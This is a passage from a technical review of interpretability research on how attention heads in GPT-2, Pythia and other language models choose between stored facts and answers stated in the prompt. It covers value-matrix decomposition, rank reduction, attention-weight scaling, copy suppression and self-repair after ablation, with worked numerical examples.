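For each part, the head projects its input onto the direction r, multiplies the result by the singular value s, and adds that multiple of the write direction u to the residual stream. The parts are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. Multiplying u by the vocabulary matrix shows which tokens' logits it would raise most.

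Yu and colleagues list the top ten tokens for 64 such directions in head 15.7. One list includes "Italian", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples". Others group Greece with Athens, and Japan with Tokyo and Singapore. Less tidy lists consist of fragments such as "WA" and "wa", or of "egg", "Jets" and "Yuan". The context head's lists are mostly punctuation and unrelated pieces of words. Yu and colleagues conclude that head 15.7 carries geographical information and has no general role in favouring true statements, which fits its failure on COUNTERFACT.

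The paper labels the context head inconsistently, which weakens this comparison. The main results concern head 19.14, but the weight analysis concerns head 19.4. Unless this is a misprint, the head with the uninterpretable lists is not the one that was rescaled.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* applied the same decomposition to Pythia-6.9B. The lists for head L20H18, which favours the stored answer, contained places and languages. Those for L15H17, which favours the in-context answer, showed little beyond grammatical patterns, as one might expect from a head that copies whatever it attends to. The lists did not always match the heads' behaviour well. L21H7 affects answers about organisations, but its lists contained food, clothing and hobbies. L24H5 had very clear lists, mostly of English-speaking Commonwealth countries, but it favours the in-context answer for locations and the stored answer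 for languages.

That last case shows a general limit of the method. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, since reversing both u and r leaves the product unchanged, and on a given prompt the input may point along r or against it. If it points against r, the head lowers the scores of the tokens on the list. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured this problem for single channels of attention heads, each made up of one row of the value matrix and the matching column of the output matrix. Predictions of which tokens a channel would promote were right only 47% to 49% of the time when they ignored the sign of the value the channel had gathered, no better than chance.

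The decomposition also ranks directions by how strongly the head would amplify them, not by how often they occur in real prompts, so a highly ranked direction may hardly ever be active. A head can be useful for control even without readable directions, as Yu and colleagues' second memory head, 11.11, shows.

### The value matrix as an associative memory

The lists for head 15.7 suggest that some associations, such as the one between Italy and Naples, are in the head's own weights. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a value matrix can hold such associations.

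They start from cases where adding a true sentence to a prompt makes a model recall a fact incorrectly. GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answers Chicago if the prompt first says that the tower is not in Chicago. Gemma-2B makes the same mistake, and LLaMA-7B does so when the sentence is repeated several times. On COUNTERFACT, putting "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt whose false answer was Guam made models more likely to prefer that answer, and repeating the sentence increased the effect. Simple copying does not explain all of this, because mentioning France was enough to make "French" more likely in a question about language.

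Jiang and colleagues explain this by treating each word in the prompt as a clue that raises the scores of related answers, whatever the sentence says about it. In "The capital of France is", for instance, "capital" suggests capital cities and "France" suggests French things, and Paris fits both. They built an artificial task with this structure, in which each token has a code of m binary features and the prompt consists mostly of tokens whose codes are close to the answer's. The answer is never counted as one of its own clues.

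They then constructed a value matrix that solves a simple version of the task in a single layer. If e_t is the vector for token t, the matrix is

W_V = Σ_t e_t (sum of e_t′ over the tokens t′ that differ from t in one feature)ᵀ

Each term links the neighbours of an answer to that answer. When attention is spread evenly over the prompt, a candidate's score is the fraction of prompt tokens that are its neighbours. The table shows some scores for the prompt 001, 001, 010, 100, in which every token is one feature away from the correct answer, 000.

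| Candidate | Score if W_V copies its input unchanged | Score with the constructed W_V |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0.75 |

With a value matrix that copies its input, the transformer outputs 001, the most frequent token in the prompt, whereas with the constructed matrix it outputs 000, which does not appear there. Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer with this kind of matrix can reach any desired error rate above zero if the prompt is long enough.

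Training produced a value matrix similar to the constructed one. Replacing the trained matrix with the constructed one did not significantly reduce accuracy, and the most important directions of the two matrices were closer to each other than to those of matrices with random links. Fixing the value matrix as a plain copy, so that it could not learn, clearly reduced accuracy on short prompts.

These results show that a value matrix can store associations, and that training can put them there when no other part of the network can hold them. The network had one layer, no MLPs and no residual stream, and its "value matrix" combined W_V and W_O. In a real model, MLPs could store the same associations. The theory still explains why scaling a memory head is imprecise. If the head's value matrix holds many associations, multiplying it by −0.7 reverses all of them, including the one between Italy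 and Naples, when the aim was only to stop the model from producing "Warsaw".

### Removing part of a matrix

A more selective edit keeps only some of the singular directions. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduce LASER, which decomposes a whole weight matrix as above and keeps only the parts with the largest singular values. The number of parts kept is the rank of the new matrix.

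The best single-matrix edit found for GPT-J kept only 1% of the rank of one MLP matrix in the last layer. On COUNTERFACT questions, with no false statement in the prompt, it raised accuracy on held-out data from 13.1% to 24.0%. Predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse. The gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely in GPT-J's training data. Reducing the rank of MLP matrices in several layers raised accuracy further, to 29.2%. The best single-matrix edit for Llama 2 raised accuracy much less, from 35.6% to 37.6%.

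In attention, by contrast, Sharma and colleagues could cut the query, key, value and output matrices of GPT-J heavily without much harm, but gained little by it. They then searched only MLP matrices in their other models and datasets, so their evidence that editing attention brings small gains comes from one model and one dataset. They also treated the value matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix. A direction that matters for a single memory head could be too small to survive a cut to the combined matrix, or could remain after a cut that removes directions from other heads.

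The deleted parts of the MLP matrix contained more than noise. When Sharma and colleagues kept only those parts, GPT-J tended to produce common words such as "the", or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the full matrix holds several conflicting responses, which together produce a generic word.

However, a model that outputs a generic word has not always failed to recall the fact. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) applied LASER to the MLPs of Pythia-1B and prompted the model with "Madrid is located in".

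| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The full model continued with "the north of Spain", which names the country, but not as the next token. It answered "Spain" directly when the prompt ended with "in the country of". A test that scores only the next token counts the first answer as wrong, so part of the improvement on COUNTERFACT may reflect a change in phrasing.

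Chen and colleagues also studied where such generic predictions come from, using small transformers trained on artificial sequences. After a certain trigger token, the next token was either a token the network had to look up earlier in the sequence or, half of the time, a fixed noise token standing in for "the". In a two-layer network with MLPs, the second MLP learned the noise token and attention learned to find the correct token. Without that MLP, the network gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98. Their analysis of early training suggests this division arises because the MLP can learn the fixed association from few examples, while the value matrix has a noisier learning signal and needs many more.

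In a network without MLPs, the value matrix has to hold both the correct outputs and the noise token. Chen and colleagues found that the noise token then occupied a single direction, the one with the smallest nonzero singular value. An example with invented scores illustrates this, using a matrix that should map each of two possible inputs to itself but sometimes to "the".

| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of "the" | Probability of the right token |
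|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, full matrix | 4 | −7 | 3 | 73% |
| Input 2, full matrix | −7 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Part common to both inputs | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | |
| Input 1 without the common part | 5.5 | −5.5 | 0 | 99.6% |

The common part makes "the" more likely regardless of the input, and the remaining part distinguishes 1 from 2. The common part has the smaller singular value (5.2 against 11), so cutting the rank to one removes it and leaves the correct mapping. Chen and colleagues proved that training leads to this arrangement for two inputs and moderate noise.

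This result comes closest to showing that deleting part of a value matrix can change which kind of answer a model gives. But the two kinds it compares are generic and specific words. Chen and colleagues group factual recall with copying from the prompt, because both combine information from several words. Warsaw and London would therefore both be specific answers, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a stored fact to occupy the smallest direction. The direction that separates Warsaw from Paris might well be one of the largest in a memory head. Large models also have MLPs, which stored the noise token in the artificial networks that included them.

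### Editing chosen entries and rows

Few experiments directly test edits to individual value-matrix entries, and none of those here changes chosen entries of one head's value matrix and then counts stored and in-context answers. One likely reason is that the entries are arbitrary, so zeroing the same entry can have different effects in two heads that otherwise behave identically. Sharma and colleagues zeroed the smallest individual weights of GPT-J's matrices, layer by layer, and again saw accuracy rise when they pruned late MLPs. But they chose weights by size and did not try to find those belonging to a particular fact.

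To insert a new fact, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, allowing each weight to change by at most 0.001. They compared the generated text with that from their MLP edit and concluded that MLPs govern recall of the fact, while late attention governs which words come next. Because they changed all three kinds of matrix at once, the comparison cannot show the effect of changing the value matrix alone.

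Two more recent methods add attention to existing MLP edits. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) treats an attention projection matrix as an associative memory, much as the theory above does, and divides each edit between attention and MLPs according to how well restoring each one recovers the fact in causal tracing. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) first inserts 1,000 facts by editing MLPs, then fits corrections for a selected group of heads. Correcting about 16 heads worked best on most measures. Choe and colleagues recommend that edits to Qwen models target attention more than MLPs, because they found that early attention matters for recall in those models. All of this work is meant to replace a fact, which is a different goal from making the model prefer one of two answers already available to it.

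*Through the Looking Glass* gives a practical reason why changing a value row alone may not be enough. An MLP unit's output at a position depends only on that position, so an edit there has its full effect. An attention head averages over the positions it reads, which can dilute an edit. If an edit adds 4 to one entry of London's value vector, and the last position gives London an attention weight of 0.25, only 1 reaches the last position. The paper put the same new row into one channel of every head and compared what each head gathered with the value at its current position. The correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.75, so the same edit had quite different effects across heads. A single edit strength was too small for some heads and too large for others. Edits succeeded when the paper also changed the queries and keys, so that the head attended to the right position, and set the strength relative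 to the head's normal range.

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries and keys also contain entries more than five times the average size for their head. These entries appear at similar positions in many heads of models such as Llama and Gemma, but not in the value vectors. When the researchers replaced them with averages while Llama 3 8B read its prompt, the model's success at finding a short number hidden in a text fell from 100% to 9%, and to zero with longer texts. Its accuracy on a set of facts about cities fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%.

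They conclude that these entries matter much more for using context than for recalling stored facts. But some of the damage looks more general than a loss of access to the context. On film reviews, where the model only has to classify the opinion as positive or negative, accuracy fell to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the generated text became highly repetitive. The tests also included no prompt in which a stored answer competed with one in the context.

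## Scaling a single attention weight

Scaling the value vector of "London" changes what every later position receives from that word. Ortu and colleagues made a narrower edit, changing how strongly one head attends to one word from one position. Making this edit in two heads raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small favoured the true answer from 4% to about 50%. The two heads lower the score of the false answer and do not seem to supply the true one.

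### The edit

Take the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Let i be the position of the last word and j the position of "Google". The softmax first computes the attention weights as usual, and then the researchers multiply one of them:

A_ij ← α A_ij

Only one term of the head's sum changes, so the head output changes by

change in output_i = (α − 1) A_ij W_O v_j

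The same expression describes scaling the value vector of "Google", but here it holds only at position i. The change can then affect the prediction directly or through later blocks at the last position.

Because the edit comes after the softmax, the weights for position i no longer sum to one. Suppose the head gives "Google" a weight of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the other words. With α = 5, the weight on "Google" becomes 3.0, the others still total 0.4, and the row sums to 3.4. Normally, a head takes a weighted average of value vectors, so the most weight it can give "Google" is 1. No prompt could produce a weight of 3.0, so the later layers never received such an output during training. In this example, any α above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, pushes the weight on "Google" above 1 and takes the head outside its normal range.

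Applying the factor inside the softmax, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, would avoid the problem but have much less effect, since the weight on "Google" would rise only to 3.0/3.4 = 0.88. The order also matters at α = 0. Geva and colleagues blocked attention before the softmax, which then divides the lost weight among the remaining words. Ortu and colleagues' edit leaves the combined weight of those words at 0.4, so the head's output loses only the part that came from "Google".

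GPT-2's value vectors include a constant, b_V. After the edit, b_V contributes 3.4 times its usual amount to the head output, unless the software has already moved it into the layer's output bias. Two implementations of the same edit can therefore differ by a fixed vector.

### Two weights in GPT-2 small, three in Pythia-6.9B

Ortu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to choose the heads. In GPT-2 small, several heads strongly favoured the false answer, including L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the network's total contribution against the false answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they chose L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8.

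At the last position, the most active heads attend mainly to the false answer, whether they promote it or oppose it. Attention weights alone therefore cannot show which of the two a head does, because that depends on what the head outputs. The researchers multiplied the opposing heads' attention weight on the false answer by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and report that 5 worked best in both models. With that factor, the true answer won on about 50% of prompts in each model, up from 4% in GPT-2 small and 30% in Pythia-6.9B.

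They stress that they changed only two attention weights out of 33,264 in GPT-2 small and three out of 270,848 in Pythia-6.9B. The first total is what 144 heads would have on a prompt of 21 tokens. But only 3,024 of those weights determine how much the last position attends to each token, and the rest belong to earlier positions. The two edits were also large, and they acted on the two heads that already opposed the false answer most. The result shows that a few heads can strongly affect this test, but the fraction of weights changed makes the edit sound smaller than it is.

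*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated the experiment on the original 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and counted the true answers at each scaling factor. The middle columns of the table continue the invented example, in which the weight starts at 0.6.

| α | Weight on the false answer | Sum of the row | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 412 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1,377 |
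| 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 70 |

A factor of 10 did slightly better than 5, contrary to the original report, though the difference is only 2.4 percentage points. As the factor α rises, true answers at first replace false ones. At much larger factors the model starts to produce other tokens, and at 100 it hardly ever gives the true answer.

The top of the table shows how much the two heads matter at their normal strength. Setting both weights to zero loses 347 of the 412 true answers, or about 3.5% of all prompts. At α = 5, the same two weights add more than 4,600 true answers. The heads can therefore determine the answers to about half of the prompts when amplified, but they determine very few in the unaltered model.

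Ortu and colleagues report that removing both heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The replication's result at α = 0 is also 0.65%, but that setting removes only what each head reads from the false answer. The heads may contribute little else on these prompts, or the original "removal" may have been this same edit.

As a control, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* scaled randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small, using four random draws. With factors up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. With larger factors, it sometimes gave neither answer. Scaling an arbitrary head in those layers is therefore not enough. However, many of the random heads may have barely attended to the false answer, and multiplying an attention weight of 0.01 by 5 changes very little. A stricter control would compare edits that add vectors of similar size. L10H0 and L10H10 would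 be good candidates because they attend strongly to the false answer and promote it, so strengthening them should produce more false answers.

### When "ablation" means strengthening

When Dotsinski and colleagues applied the edit with α = 5 to their 6,098 cleaned GPT-2 prompts, the number of true answers rose from 304 to 2,722, or 44.6% of all prompts. (Their figure of 46.15% leaves out the 199 prompts on which the model gave neither answer.) The effect therefore remains after removing facts that GPT-2 small did not know.

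Their paper calls this edit "ablation" and labels the results "ablated", although a factor of 5 strengthens the heads' effect. In one place it also says L10H7 and L11H10 contribute most to the false answer, when they actually promote the true one. Removing these heads cuts true answers to about a sixth, but a reader could easily conclude that it raises them about ninefold. The paper also uses "ablation" for setting a head in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, so readers have to check the value of α each time.

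### Lowering the false answer

L10H7 and L11H10 work by lowering the false token's score, rather than by bringing the stored answer to the last position. Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the vocabulary matrix and found that these two heads gave the false token scores of −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the network. Their scores for the true token were below the average for their layers. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed on their own prompts, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, that the heads lower the false token.

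The true answer can still end up with the highest logit, because the model often ranks it second. In the invented example below, each of the two heads lowers the false answer's logit by α and changes nothing else. The first three columns of numbers give the logits without the two heads.

| Prompt | False answer | True answer | "the" | Output at α = 1 | Output at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model knows well | 17 | 12 | 10 | False answer (15) | True answer (12) |
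| Fact the model barely knows | 17 | 8 | 10 | False answer (15) | "the" (10) |

At α = 5, the false answer falls to 7 on both prompts. The model then outputs whichever token now scores highest, which is the true answer only if another part of the network has already raised its score enough.

This something else may be copying rather than recall. At α = 10, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of prompts whose subject contains it, such as "Honda Aviator", but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of outputs were neither the true nor the false answer. These percentages imply that more than four-fifths of the 5,274 true answers came from prompts on which the model could copy the maker's name from the subject. The edit doesn't suppress this copying because it scales only the heads' attention to the false answer. Strengthening the entire output of both heads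 might have suppressed the name in the subject too.

L10H7 and L11H10 are therefore memory heads only in the sense that their output favours the stored answer on this test. They differ from Yu and colleagues' head 15.7, whose weights link countries with cities. Strengthening 15.7 helps only where it holds the right association, whereas lowering the false answer helps whichever answer ranks next. This may be why strengthening 15.7 added so few stored answers. Ortu and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference, including their wider range of subjects, the form of their prompts and their more focused edit.

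### L10H7 on ordinary text

The fullest account of L10H7 comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, who studied the head on ordinary web text instead of prompts about facts. They describe what it does in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
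3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves room for "war".

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and sampled from the 5% of predictions that this harmed most. Those predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible. A word from the text was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens before the head acted, the head gave that word one of its two largest attention weights, and the word was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

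They also tested the account on the head's weights, without using any text. First they asked what the head would write if it read a single token t and nothing else:

effect on all logits = W_U W_O W_V e_t

Here W_U is the vocabulary matrix, and e_t is the token's vector after the first MLP layer. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

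The other calculation concerned where the head attends. The researchers made a query from the direction in the residual stream that predicts t, then compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was t itself in 95.7% of cases. If the token the model is about to predict already appears in the text, L10H7 thus tends to attend to it and make that token a less likely prediction.

On the iPhone prompt, heads in earlier layers, such as L9H6 and L9H9, promote "Google". That prediction is already in the residual stream when L10H7 forms its query, so L10H7 attends to "Google" and lowers its score. This process requires no information about who developed the iPhone. McDougall and colleagues also tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where an induction head raises the score of the next token in the repetition. L10H7 lowered that score more than any other head in GPT-2 small,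 although random tokens state no facts. L10H7 also lowers the score of the correct answer, "Mary", on the sentences about John and Mary.

How much of the head's behaviour does copy suppression explain? To measure this, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept what it read from a word only if that word was among the 5% of words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. From that they kept only the part that lowered the word's own score, and they replaced the output from all other words with averages. They then compared the damage with that of averaging away the head's entire direct effect:

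effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones. D_kept is its average when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is its average when the whole direct effect is removed. The result was 76.9%.

That number depends on the measure. It is 82% for the net change in the model's loss, but only 45% for the absolute size of the change on each prediction. The same two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score above 50% is not by itself a sign of copy suppression, though L10H7 had the highest score of the heads tested.

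The account of when the head becomes active is weaker. McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the directions that predict words in the text, which preserved 25% of its effect. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting corrections for each token raised this to 61%. Some other part of the residual stream must affect the head's attention, and the researchers do not know what it represents. This makes it hard to predict how strongly L10H7 will act on a new prompt, even if its effect on the words it reads is fairly clear.

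The head also makes GPT-2 small less confident. McDougall and colleagues found that it spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. (They also write that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, which doesn't fit that finding and may be a slip.)

### Suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked suppressing heads through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the same kind of sentence about John and Mary, where the right answer is "Mary" and the plausible wrong answer is the repeated name, "John".

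Early in training, the models ranked the repeated name above the correct one. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the smallest model ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppressed it had almost no effect. The table tracks that head, L8H9, in the smallest model.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
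|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The right name now had the higher logit on 68.7% of prompts. Across the three models, replacing this one head's weights closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models.

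This order of events fits one of McDougall and colleagues' guesses, that such heads exist to correct crude copying by other heads, but does not establish it. Dahiya and Blondin say they cannot explain why copying develops first. Their head may also work differently from L10H7, since they selected it because it helps the model choose the right name, whereas L10H7 lowers the right name's score in sentences of this kind.

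### When the prompt states the true answer

If L10H7 and L11H10 suppress whatever the model is about to copy, they should also suppress true statements. Ortu and colleagues had tested only false statements, so the copied answer was always the false one. Their results therefore could not distinguish general copy suppression from a mechanism that acts against claims the model has learned are false.

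To test whether the heads act only against false claims or suppress copying in general, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* put the true answer into the first sentence of the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make little difference here in the first case, but should make the model give the true answer less often in the second.

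GPT-2 small gave the true answer steadily less often as α rose, on fewer than 90% of prompts at α = 5 and fewer than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also gave the true answer on fewer than 70% of prompts at α = 10, and otherwise it mostly continued with "the" or "also".

The fall is smaller than the one for false answers, which lost about half of the prompts at α = 5. A simpler explanation than partial selectivity is that the heads act exactly as they did in the earlier example, but the true answer starts from a higher logit. When the prompt contains "Apple", both copying and recall support that word. Suppose that together they give "Apple" a logit of 23 without the two heads, while "the" has 10. If each head subtracts α, "Apple" still wins at α = 5, with 13, but loses at α = 10, with 3.

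Scaling by a factor of 10 takes the heads so far outside their normal range that it might damage any answer, and outputs such as "the" and "also" would fit general damage as well as suppression. The random heads are some evidence against general damage, since scaling them by up to 10 mostly left the copied answer in place. A head's own contribution is also proportional to α, so if it directly lowers "Apple" at α = 10, it also does so at α = 1, but by less. Together with the evidence from L10H7's weights, this makes general copy suppression a much more likely explanation than damage, at least in GPT-2 small. The case for the three heads in Pythia-6.9B depends mainly on the change in answers, because there is no comparable analysis of their weights.

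At α = 5, the edit raises GPT-2 small's accuracy by about 46 percentage points when the statement is false. If the unaltered model repeats true statements almost every time, the edit lowers accuracy by at least 10 points when the statement is true. On prompts like these, the edit would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the statements were false.

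## How the rest of the network responds to an intervention

When a researcher removes a head, later layers receive a different residual stream and change their outputs. The change in the answer reflects both the loss of the head and the response of the later layers, so it can be much smaller than the head's contribution. The invented numbers below show how much each part of a model adds to Warsaw's lead over London.

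| | Intact model | Head removed, later heads held fixed | Head removed, later heads free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Later heads | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Rest of the model | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Warsaw's lead | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The head adds 3 logits directly, but later heads restore 2 of them once it is gone. Removing the head therefore lowers Warsaw's lead by only 1, and the model still answers Warsaw. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation as

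self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

which here gives −1 − (−3) = 2. The result can also be negative, when later components needed the head's output and perform worse without it.

Direct logit attribution would score this head at 3, and ablation would score it at 1. Both are correct, but they have different uses. The 3 is what the head contributed to the intact model's answer, so it helps explain that answer. Someone who wants to change the answer needs the 1, because it includes the later heads' response, which will also occur when the intervention is in use.

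### What restores the answer

Some of the repair comes from backup heads. Earlier research on the sentences about John and Mary had identified eight backups for GPT-2 small's three name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers and found that Mary's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the repair.

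Weaker suppression has a similar effect. When the heads that promote a word are ablated, a copy-suppression head such as L10H7 suppresses that word less. Suppose a head adds 3 to Warsaw's logit and a later component cancels 70% of that. Together they add 0.9, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.9, even though no other component has started to promote Warsaw.

Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave like this. They removed a late head, L30H8, from Llama-7B and looked only at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of those cases, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the lost direct effect. Which neurons compensate varies from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

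The final normalisation can also restore part of a logit, without any head or neuron changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

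For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributed 0.5 to it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Normalisation has less effect on which of two answers ranks higher. It multiplies the logits for Warsaw and London by the same factor, apart from a small constant in some models, so it can widen or narrow the gap between them but rarely reverses it. If London is ahead after a head is removed, this kind of repair increases its lead.

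### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the main measurement on factual recall in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. None of the prompts contained a false statement. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

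For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggests, even though later layers may also depend on it. In the reported examples, a single later attention layer contributed much more than before, while late MLPs, which normally lowered the leading answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, whose original direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response.

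An earlier hypothesis was that models learn this redundancy from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still has the redundancy, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor models that still work without them.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and removing a single head might have a different effect, so Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads on ordinary text from the Pile. In several model families, the network still compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of this self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the network overcompensated and predicted the right token better without the head. The average amount of self-repair is therefore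 a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each cause contributed to the repair. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the answer "Mary" in GPT-2 XL, the model Jin and colleagues had used for head pruning. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which backup responses supplied 0.51, weaker copy suppression 0.32, and normalisation 0.14.

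In a comparison of six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. This was partly because copy suppression was much stronger in the smaller model (1.1 logits against 0.2), so it could decrease by more. Restoration also tended to decrease with size in the OPT models.

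If this trend holds for knowledge conflicts, ablations understate the contributions of heads more in small models, which most of this research has used, than in large ones. But the trend comes from one task, which requires no stored facts. The 70% repair in Chinchilla 7B shows that a fairly large model can still restore much of a loss, at least in factual recall when a whole layer is missing.

### Does the network react, or just stop opposing?

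Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components always respond in the same way to the signal that an ablation removes, and that the ablation only reveals this response. The word "repair" suggests instead that these components detect damage and then compensate for it.

To test the idea, they asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of removing those neurons, they moved their activations in steps, from the normal value to the value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Most later components changed along a straight line instead:

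contribution = constant + γ × strength of the signal

A negative γ means the component contributes more to the verdict as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a negative γ, 16 had a positive one, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to contributions at three signal strengths also predicted contributions at two held-out strengths, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

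This is good evidence against a sudden switch on that task. It is less clear whether it explains all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question and chose components whose output vectors were linked to words about truth. They also call every component with a negative γ a counterweight, even if it already favours the right answer. That term suits a suppressing neuron better than the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contributed 0.57 towards "Mary" before the name movers were removed.

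Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures are shares of different quantities. Also, removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while reversing a signal may not.

Layers also correct one another without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and the correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so correction between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

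A proportional response would also partly cancel the effect of strengthening a head. Doubling the output of the head in the opening example would directly add another 3 logits, but later heads would remove 2, leaving a gain of 1. This could be another reason strengthening the memory head in Pythia-1.4b produced so few additional stored answers. The assumption of proportionality is unreliable for very large scaling factors, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off outside the normal range of activations.

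### Two heads that each look unimportant

Self-repair is particularly misleading when two heads can do the same job. In this invented example, head B raises Warsaw's score only if head A has not already done so, and A makes up for most of what B adds.

| Heads removed | Warsaw's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | |
| A | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | −2 | 4 |

Removing head A or head B alone doesn't change the answer, and their separate effects add up to 1. Removing both has an effect of 4 and changes the answer to London. A search that tests heads one at a time would probably discard both. Direct logit attribution would find A if A writes strongly towards Warsaw, but it could miss B, which writes little until A is removed.

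Gong and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head individually. They also proved that scores for individual heads in the intact model can completely fail to distinguish a backup from a head that does nothing, because an entirely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect.

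Their solution is to remove the known heads first and see which others become more important:

score of head B = size of B's effect with A removed − size of B's effect with A present

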